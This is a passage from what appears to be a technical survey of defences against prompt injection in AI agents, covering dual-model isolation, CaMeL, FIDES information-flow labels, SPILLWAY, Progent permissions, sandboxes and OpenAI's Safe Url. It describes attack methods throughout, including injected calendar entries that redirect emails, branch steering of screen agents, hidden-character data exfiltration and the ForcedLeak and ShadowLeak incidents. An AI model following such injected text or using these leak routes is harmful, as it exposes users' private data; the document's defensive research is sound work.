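The privileged model can do this because its decision depends only on what each variable is for. It can treat `$VAR2` as a schedule without reading it, just as a programmer can write an instruction to print a customer's name without knowing the name. Even if the stranger completely controls the quarantined model, that model can't send an email or choose the recipient.

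The quarantined model can still write a false summary. It can also include in that summary anything else the controller has given it, so it should receive only what it needs. If the privileged model passed it the user's recent emails as background on each meeting, the stranger's entry could make it copy private messages into the email to the boss. In plan-then-execute, the model that fills in the blank may have access to even more, because it normally sees everything the agent has read so far.

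Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's answers. If the answer must come from a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", the controller can check it and pass it on. The privileged model can then respond to what the text means, though an attacker can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong answer. Jacob and colleagues extended this exception to numbers and other narrow data types.

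Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The user also still sees the quarantined model's output, and a summary could persuade them to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website.

Google partly based a safeguard in its Chrome browser on this pattern, but the separation is weaker. The model that plans the agent's actions still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google, the critic receives only metadata about the action. That makes the critic harder to attack, but the user still depends on it to catch bad actions.

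### Programs and their branches

Code then execute replaces the plan with a computer program. For the calendar request, the model might write:

```
entries = calendar.read(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this schedule", entries)
email.write(summary, "john.doe@example.com")
```

A program can also contain loops and conditions. Suppose the user also wants the schedule sent to a deputy if the calendar shows a day out of the office. The model can write that branch before the program reads the calendar. The stranger could then get the schedule sent to the deputy by adding a false day away to the calendar, but couldn't add a recipient that the program doesn't mention.

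Websites make this harder because an agent often can't see which actions are available until it has opened a page. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by writing a programming interface for each website in their tests. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program using that interface and tests it on mock data. Separate software then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the model that wrote it gets a restricted error report and tries to repair the code without seeing any website data.

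They compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with browser and programming interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya was slower but completed more tasks, so planning ahead doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Much of its lead over the browser-only agent may come from the programming interface, since the other step-by-step agent also did better with one. The researchers built these interfaces by hand and assume that the website's operator and code can be trusted. They also exclude attacks that change the outcome without adding an action, such as a seller tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit.

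Many common web tasks seem to suit this approach. Piet and colleagues examined WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar websites. They judged that a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks without any model reading the pages. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, such as product reviews, but none needed outside text to supply new steps. The researchers analysed the tasks rather than testing a working agent, and they assumed that every website had a complete, trustworthy interface. The result also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, since a user might well ask an agent to do whatever an email from the boss says, which would require outside text to supply the steps.

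Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a particular point could open a file or delete it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, with branches for situations that might arise. A quarantined model looked at the screen and supplied click locations. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

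The researchers found that an attacker could exploit these branches. For example, a plan might include a step to close a cookie notice if one appears, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click it and open a malicious website. They call this branch steering. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped only some of these attacks, and an altered image got past a check by a second model.

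The separation also made the agent less reliable. Foerster and colleagues report that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of the same 109 tasks. Results depended mainly on which model wrote the plan, so better planning models may improve reliability.

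### An email assistant and a coding agent

In a case study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these designs to make the assistant only slightly less useful. A user might ask about the status of a project or ask the assistant to announce a holiday. The user's request usually determines which actions are needed and in what order, so the assistant can plan them before it reads any messages. The dual-model pattern should also work for most requests, because the assistant rarely needs new instructions from an email.

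Replying to an email is more dangerous. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the information a sender wants and send it back. If the sender is an attacker, the plan already includes searching the user's mail and sending the attacker a message. Hidden text could make the assistant look for other private information and encode it in the reply with characters the user can't see. Every action would be in the plan, and a user who checked the reply before it went out might not notice.

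A coding agent loses much more when it can't read outside text. It needs documentation to learn how to use a software package, but that documentation could make it write insecure code or install malware. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal list of functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent never sees the explanations or examples. In a commentary on their paper, Willison questioned whether even this was safe, since a short function name could suggest a destructive command.

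Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, measured how much performance agents lose on 232 bug-fixing tasks when untrusted text is kept away from decisions. They hid instructions in the bug reports that told the agent to create or delete a file. In their own design, Twin Agent, one agent reads the report and passes short hints to another, which can edit the code but can't see the report. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

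| Design | Bugs fixed | Successful fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads the report and edits the code | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Separate agents, with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, with hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

The design with no communication is an extreme case, because the agent editing the code never learned what the bug was. It is stricter than the design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, which learned only the type and location of each bug, falls between the two.

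Twin Agent restores the lost performance by allowing free-text hints between the two agents, but this also removes the guarantee. A detector checks each hint, and the researchers expect short injections to be less persuasive than long ones. When they attacked the system using knowledge of its design, they could make the first agent forward a malicious hint every time. The hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all tasks) the second agent carried out the attack.

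Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and the attack failed every time. They conclude that the original successes were largely random. Random successes are still a risk if an attacker can submit many bug reports and needs only one to work. The second agent also reads the code repository directly, so Twin Agent offers less protection against someone who can put text there.

### How much performance isolation costs

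CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of code then execute. When Hu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 30.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% for an agent with no defence. They say CaMeL would have completed about 35% if they had allowed it as many retries as its designers did.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like this overlook how a security guarantee can reduce requests for user approval. The undefended agent gets credit for every task it finishes, as if someone had approved all its actions. Real products often ask the user before taking a consequential step, but an agent with a security guarantee has to ask only when it can't show that an action is allowed. Kolluri and colleagues' agent needed no approvals on WASP, the benchmark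 used to attack Baya.

Both the isolation of untrusted text and the policies CaMeL can then apply to the data could also reduce CaMeL's performance. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) separated the two effects by running CaMeL with its policies on and off, using four recent models on the 21 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment. For comparison, they also ran their own system, ELBA, with its policies off, which left its access to Slack unrestricted.

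| Model | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, isolation only | CaMeL, isolation and data policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

With these models, CaMeL's isolation seems to have reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, while the policies on data cut it by more than half. However, the test had only 21 tasks, and ELBA differs from CaMeL in other ways.

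## Tracking where data came from before allowing an action

To apply its data policies, CaMeL must track where each value came from and who may see it. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and worked out its basic rules about fifty years ago.

### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most systems controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went. A program with permission to read a secret report and write to a public folder could copy the report into the folder. Her model gives every piece of data a security class and defines which classes its information may flow into. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can break those rules.

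When a program combines data from two classes, the result takes the least restrictive class that respects the limits on both. A file made from medical and financial records may therefore go only to places cleared for both. Without this rule, a program that wasn't allowed to copy a secret number into a public file could add zero to the number and copy the result. Mathematicians call the combined class a join, and Denning showed that classes with these properties form a structure called a lattice.

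Systems for agents usually give data two labels. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written the data. Confidentiality is either public or secret, depending on who may read it. *SPA* (2026), which describes a defence for agents that keep working across several requests, traces the confidentiality rule to a model by Bell and LaPadula and the integrity rule to one by Biba. The labels have this order:

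trusted ⊑ untrusted  public ⊑ secret

The symbol ⊑ means that information may flow from left to right but not back. Public data may go into a secret file, and trusted data may go into an untrusted one. The join, written ⊔, takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A summary of the user's private notes and a stranger's web page is therefore secret because of the notes and untrusted because of the web page.

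A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read a piece of data, and the join of two labels then keeps only the names on both lists. If the user, the boss and an accountant may read the calendar entry for a budget meeting, but only the user and the dentist may read the entry for a dental appointment, then only the user may read a schedule containing both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data, and the join keeps every name on either list.

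Denning describes a machine, designed by Fenton, that tagged each memory location and checked the tags while a program ran. Security engineers now call this method taint tracking, because untrusted or secret data "taints" whatever a program makes from it.

### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply taint tracking to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The planner in their Microsoft system, FIDES, consists of the model that chooses actions and the software that stores the conversation.

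This is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the model's input influenced a particular word of its output. FIDES therefore assumes that everything in the planner's context influenced everything the model writes. It labels the context with the join of the labels of all the messages in it, and gives that label to each tool call the model proposes. If the planner read the stranger's calendar entry, its context would become untrusted and secret, and a strict policy would stop it from sending any email to the boss.

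FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data that the planner doesn't need to read:

1. Software labels each tool result, or each field within it. An email's sender might be trusted while its body is untrusted.
2. If a field would make the planner's context more restrictive, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read the other fields, whereas Willison's dual-model pattern hides all untrusted results.
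3. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the planner's label and those of the variables used.
4. If the planner has to know what a variable contains, it can open it, and its context then takes on the variable's label. To limit the damage, the planner can first have the quarantined model reduce the contents to a yes or no, or to a choice from a list.
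5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. It carries out the call or refuses it, and no model takes part in the decision.

FIDES can also record an answer's type in its label. It ranks types by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers to free text. A policy can then allow a decision that depends on one untrusted yes-or-no answer but block one that depends on an untrusted paragraph. As in the dual-model pattern, an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

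Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. For email, they accept a tool call that meets either condition. An agent working from trusted data can therefore send secret data to someone not already allowed to read it, because they assume the user intended this.

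### The calendar request with labels

Suppose the user gives the boss's address in the request, and only the user may read the whole calendar. The developer's policy for `email.write` requires the recipient and the decision to send to be trusted, but allows an untrusted body.

| Step | Label on the data | Label on the planner's context | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to john.doe@example.com | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None |
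| The planner calls `calendar.read` for today | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The software stores the entries as `$VAR1` | Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | None |
| The quarantined model summarises `$VAR1`, and the software stores the summary as `$VAR2` | Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The planner calls `email.write` with the boss's address and `$VAR2` | Recipient: trusted, public; body: untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | Allowed |

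The planner never reads the stranger's entry, so the planner's context keeps its original label. The stranger can still put false information in the summary.

Suppose the user writes only "my boss" and the assistant has no address on file. The planner uses the quarantined model to look for one in the calendar, where the stranger has written that the boss has a new address.

| Step | Label on the data | Label on the planner's context | Policy check |
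|---|---|---|---|
| The quarantined model finds an address in `$VAR1`, and the software stores it as `$VAR3` | Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The planner calls `email.write` with `$VAR3` as the recipient and `$VAR2` as the body | Recipient: untrusted, secret; body: untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | Blocked |

The software can block the address without judging whether it looks suspicious. It would also block the boss's real address if the planner had taken it from the calendar. The assistant has to ask the user for the address or look it up in a contact list that strangers can't edit.

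This protection works only if the policy checks the recipient's label. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used policies that, for most tools, checked only the label on the decision to act, not the labels on the arguments. Their email policy would have allowed the call with `$VAR3` because the planner's context was still trusted. A developer who copied that policy would stop the stranger from making the agent send an extra email, but not from changing the recipient of an email the user asked for.

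### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can write anything in the untrusted data that tools read and can see the effects of some tool calls. The attacker can't watch the model's inputs and outputs, or change the user's request, the model, the developer's instructions or the tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover tool poisoning.

Against this attacker, a policy that requires trusted data blocks every consequential call based on anything untrusted, however the attacker words the text. The confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, has a mathematical definition. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data that tools use, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they contain the same public data. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

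if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce a rule that changing secret data can't change anything public if the agent takes the same steps. The email policy deliberately makes an exception when the decision to release data comes from a trusted context.

The definition leaves out what someone can learn from which steps the agent takes. Denning illustrated the problem with a one-line program:

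```
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Suppose b starts at some other number. The program never copies a into b, but anyone who sees b afterwards can tell whether a was zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and a direct copy an explicit one. An agent can leak information in the same way. If the user wants a standard notice sent to a client whenever the calendar shows a day off, the notice may be public, but the client can infer the day off from receiving it.

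A stricter property, non-interference, would rule out implicit flows too. Costa and colleagues say that for an agent, this would essentially mean forbidding any call that might change public data after a call that might have read secret data. They consider this too restrictive and accept the small leaks from implicit flows. Their guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

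This approach works only if the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, but someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. An attacker would then only need to get past the detector, and Costa and colleagues warn that relabelling can weaken the guarantee.

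Many tools have no labels. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add them gradually by tracking which data came from unlabelled tools. It is cautious while labels are incomplete, so any call it allows would also pass with the full set. Gradual labelling matters more now that FIDES is available outside the laboratory. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

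### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, with policy checks on and off. The attack figures are for GPT-4o. The other columns show completion rates without attacks, averaged across the four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
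| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Hiding data in variables prevented most of the attacks by itself, and the policy checks stopped the rest. AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks on the full system, but the researchers checked them by hand and excluded them. They didn't count an attack if the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the wording of a reply.

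The zeros are less impressive than they look because all the attacks used one fixed template, and because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This meant no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company labelling its own tools won't know which fields future attacks will use.

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, when both agents had policy checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16 more with o1. But compared with an agent that had no protection, FIDES completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1. The loss was smaller with o1, the stronger model, because it was better at using variables.

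Some of that loss is intentional. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on something the agent must read first. Many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, such as paying a bill. Once the planner reads the file, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. A genuine bill and a fraudulent one have the same label, so FIDES can't allow one and block the other without help from the user.

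### Asking the user less often

Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve a blocked call and count how many approvals an agent needs. FIDES often needs more approvals than necessary because its planner isn't given the policies. It may open an untrusted variable for a minor detail and then be blocked from sending email.

PRUDENTIA, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, shows the planner the policy for each tool and the label on its context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which changes their label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks for the assistant, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

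The agents ran AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with GPT-5. Each approval count is the total across all the tasks an agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asking before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

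With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks. With GPT-4o, however, it needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval. It also cost about twice as much per task as FIDES, or slightly more, although Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

Asking users fewer questions should help them pay attention to each one, but an endorsement is a bigger decision than an approval. If the user endorses an email with nine real jobs and one from an attacker, the policy treats all ten as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume a person would notice and stop an attack, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

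### Checking only where an action goes

Labelling everything the planner reads can protect the recipient of an email, but Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, propose a simpler check on the recipient alone. They observe that tools usually return identities in structured fields, such as an email's sender or the account in a bank transaction, while attackers usually write in free text, such as a message body.

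SPILLWAY lets the planner read tool results but checks the destination of each call that would have an effect. A recipient the user named can pass. If the address appears only in tool output, it must come from a structured field of a read-only tool and must not also appear in free text. The boss's supposed new address, which the stranger wrote in a calendar description, would fail this test.

The check also blocks some legitimate calls, such as one that sends a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these calls, and a judge model can approve others. A separate filter removes text that looks like an instruction before the planner reads it, and the judge may not approve any destination found in the removed text. Lim and colleagues found this restriction necessary because, without the filter, the judge approved a payment to an attacker when the user had only asked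 the agent to pay a bill.

The evaluation ran AgentDojo's standard attack on three models in all four environments. With the defence, none of the 2,847 attacks sent anything to the attacker's chosen destination, whereas attacks on undefended agents succeeded 30.5% of the time on average. The protected agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, close to the 54.0% for unprotected ones, and the defence added less than one model call per task.

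The filter's rules include the exact format of AgentDojo's standard attack, which makes this test easier to pass. But the destination check alone stopped every attack on the one model where the researchers tested it separately, so the result doesn't depend on the filter. They also replayed attacks written by an automated attacker called PISmith. These attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 56.8% of the time without a defence. PISmith couldn't revise its text in response to SPILLWAY, so this wasn't an adaptive test.

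SPILLWAY's guarantee is narrower than FIDES's. If the attacker can write only in free text, the basic check refuses any destination that appears in that text but not in the user's request, though the fixed rules or the judge may still allow it. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of messages, or an attacker whose own address arrives in a structured field, such as the organiser field of an invitation. Lim and colleagues tested a similar case by making the attacker the sender of the emails that carried the injections. SPILLWAY stopped all 126 attacks, but only one of them had worked on the unprotected agent, so the test provides little evidence about this weakness.

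### Limits learned from past runs

FIDES needs labels and policies, and SPILLWAY needs a list of which tool arguments count as destinations. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to learn the limits from an agent's earlier runs instead. (AgentSentry, the causal detector built by Zhang and colleagues, is a different system.)

Agent-Sentry records where each argument in a tool call came from and which calls preceded it. In one of its examples, the user asks the agent to email a woman called Lily in some test tasks, and an attacker wants the agent to email her in others. A list of approved addresses can't distinguish these cases because the address is the same. Agent-Sentry can take into account whether the address came from the user's request or from something the agent read.

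Each proposed action goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the action's place in the sequence and the sources of its arguments with those in earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as uncertain.
2. For an uncertain action, the software looks for sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the list contains them or if it can verify that they came from a trusted source.
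3. A judge model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

In the headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn while allowing 95.1% of legitimate runs, but Sequeira and colleagues used the same runs to set the limits and measure the results. When they kept the test runs separate, the same version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs, which is a better estimate of how it would perform on new requests. In their comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of only 31.0%.

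On a larger benchmark that they generated themselves, a version with a machine-learning classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. It needed the judge for only 3.1% of decisions. On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, without retraining, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. Many of those tasks require the agent to get the recipient or account number from a document, which was less common in the runs the classifier had learned from. A company would therefore need to train the classifier on past runs that closely resemble its users' future requests.

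Another weakness is that the records may be wrong. Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to record the source of each value, and that model may be under the attacker's influence at the time. The software checks some of these records against the original text, for example by searching the documents the agent has read for a value attributed to the user. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In FIDES, ordinary software attaches the labels and carries them forward, so a manipulated model cannot misreport them.

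## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Software that carries labels correctly still enforces only the policies a developer has written, and an attacker may find a harmful action that none of them covers. Developers can prepare by assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting in advance what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis for this. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a calendar invitation. A sink is an action that does harm if the attacker controls it, such as sending an email. An attack needs both, so developers look for every path from a source to a sink and try to close it.

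An agent can leak data just by opening a web page, so some sinks are easy to miss. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) put instructions in the titles and descriptions that an agent reads when it previews a link. Their agent, which used a small open model, sent out private information in about 89% of 480 runs, and its answer to the user could still look harmless.

### Three conditions for data theft

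In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The calendar assistant has all three capabilities. Removing any one of them would protect the user's schedule but make the assistant less useful.

| Condition | How a developer could remove or reduce it | What the user loses |
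|---|---|---|
| Private data | Show the assistant only when the user is free or busy | The boss gets a schedule with no meeting titles |
| Untrusted content | Hide entries from people outside the user's contacts | A genuine meeting with a new client is missing |
| A way to send data out | Let the assistant write emails but not send them | The user has to open and send each one |

Milder limits leave an agent more useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body founded by large AI companies, suggests letting an email agent write only to approved recipients. If the boss is on the list, the calendar assistant can still do its job, but it can't write to a new client.

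Willison points out that companies have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data took out. Users can open a new route by connecting tools from different companies, and no single company can check every combination. Sometimes one set of tools provides everything a leak needs. GitHub's MCP server could read problem reports from strangers and the contents of private code repositories, and it could post proposed code changes that carried private data out.

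ChatGPT now has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks most of the routes by which a deceived agent could leak data, though OpenAI says most users don't need it. The agent reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. When the setting reached personal accounts in June, Willison (2026) welcomed it but noted that injections could still make an answer wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that OpenAI doesn't guarantee the setting will stop every leak, because connected apps may provide another route.

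The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that holds no private data can still pay a fraudulent bill, and one that can't contact anyone can still delete files. Developers need other limits on actions like these.

### Fewer permissions and closed environments

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. The calendar assistant has to read today's entries and send an email. If it has no permission to search the mailbox or delete events, the stranger can't make it do either.

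Limiting what an agent can do is harder when the agent is general-purpose, because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a coding agent that summarises a file, runs code and queries company data in one session. The essay recommends granting permission for each action separately, with a credential (a digital key) that expires when the action ends. An attacker who steals the credential then has little time to use it. However, a deceived agent can still misuse the credential before it expires, and one email from a stranger can be enough to deceive it.

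Permission to run code is especially broad, since code can do many different things. Developers therefore run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files a program can reach and which servers it can contact. In a sandbox with no network connection, an injection might ruin the files inside but couldn't send them to anyone. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that developers have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

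A common compromise is to let the agent connect only to a list of trusted sites, but somebody has to keep the list up to date. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. As O'Reilly recounts, the attacker's text arrived through a form for sales enquiries and stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process it. The agent then sent customer data to a domain that was still on Salesforce's trusted list, although its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about $5.

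### Permissions for one task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, automate least privilege by having a model write new rules for each request. For the calendar request, there could be two:

- Allow `calendar.read` if the date is today.
- Allow `email.write` if the recipient is john.doe@example.com.

Ordinary software checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows, such as an email to the stranger.

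Some tasks need more permissions once they are under way. For example, if a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, the agent has to read the email before it knows that it must post a message on Slack. Progent's model therefore proposes new rules as tool results arrive. But an attacker may have written part of a tool result, so tool results can contain requests for harmful permissions as well as useful ones.

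Progent deals with this by checking whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The software applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old policy didn't. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares the two policies, so a deceived model can't give itself a new permission.

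A narrower policy can pass the check and still be unsafe. Suppose the user writes only "my boss", and the first policy lets the assistant email anyone. After reading the stranger's entry, the model might narrow the rule to the stranger's address. The new policy would pass without approval because the old one already allowed emails to that address. A policy based on labels could block the address because of where it came from.

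When Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers had the software approve every expansion of the agent's permissions, as a careless user might. Three adaptive attacks, including attempts to make the model loosen its rules, raised the success rate only slightly.

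When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. That result depends partly on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer is security-conscious and would reject any malicious recipient. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make.

*Progent* controls only tool calls, so an attacker can still corrupt the text of an answer or a permitted email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand.

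### Caps and reversible actions

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and the employer expects some of them to succeed. Software therefore caps the refunds a customer can receive and flags emails that look like phishing, which limits the company's loss when the worker believes a false story.

The cap has to cover repeated requests as well as single ones. If an agent can refund up to $50 at a time, with no limit on the number of refunds, an attacker can keep asking for more. Adding a limit of ten refunds a day caps the company's daily loss at $500.

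Ordinary code should enforce the cap, because the same attack might also deceive a second model. In O'Reilly's example, an attacker gets a purchasing agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, but the software rejects it because the limit is $50,000. The software also requires a person to approve anything above $10,000 and accepts only vendors on the company's register. If an email asks the agent to pay an outstanding balance, the model can read the amount from the email, but the software checks that amount against the company's records.

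Spending caps do little against small thefts, such as the $3 fee in the fake software documentation that Zscaler found. An attacker who collects $3 from each of many agents could still make a lot of money.

Developers can also make actions reversible. An assistant could move deleted files to a recovery folder, or hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files within a project without a safety check on each edit, partly because programmers can review the changes in version control, which keeps earlier versions. Stolen information can't be recovered this way, so any check on an action that discloses private data has to happen before the action.

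### Checking an address before opening it

In ShadowLeak, the 2025 attack on Deep Research, the agent leaked an employee's details in a request for a web page. OpenAI's Safe Url is meant to stop this kind of leak. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an attacker's server, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to ignore them.

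Safe Url checks the exact web address instead. OpenAI has a crawler that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address already in the index probably doesn't contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. A web address that someone has just made up to include an employee's name and home address shouldn't be in the index.

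When an address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can look at the address and decide whether to open it. OpenAI applies the check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Its two posts about Safe Url give no figures for how many leaks it stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing.

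The security blog Embrace The Red had reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a protection that December, but the blog reported that this first version could be bypassed and was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the current design a significant improvement, but says that small leaks are still possible. An agent's choice of which public pages to open can reveal information. OpenAI's developers also have to remember to use the protection in each new product.

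Anthropic similarly restricts which links Claude can open. In July, Willison (2026) described how a researcher used a gap in that restriction to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Neither company's link check would stop the calendar assistant from emailing the stranger, because email is a different sink.

### What people approve

Sometimes only the user knows whether an action is right. If a calendar entry gives a new address for the boss, asking the user could stop an attack that a cap or a sandbox would miss. But this works only if the question shows the details that matter and the user reads it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the confirmation window kept the stolen messages out of view. Approving a tool once also doesn't protect the user if the tool's owner later changes its description.

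Users are less likely to read permission prompts carefully when they see them often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to look more closely at some decisions than others.

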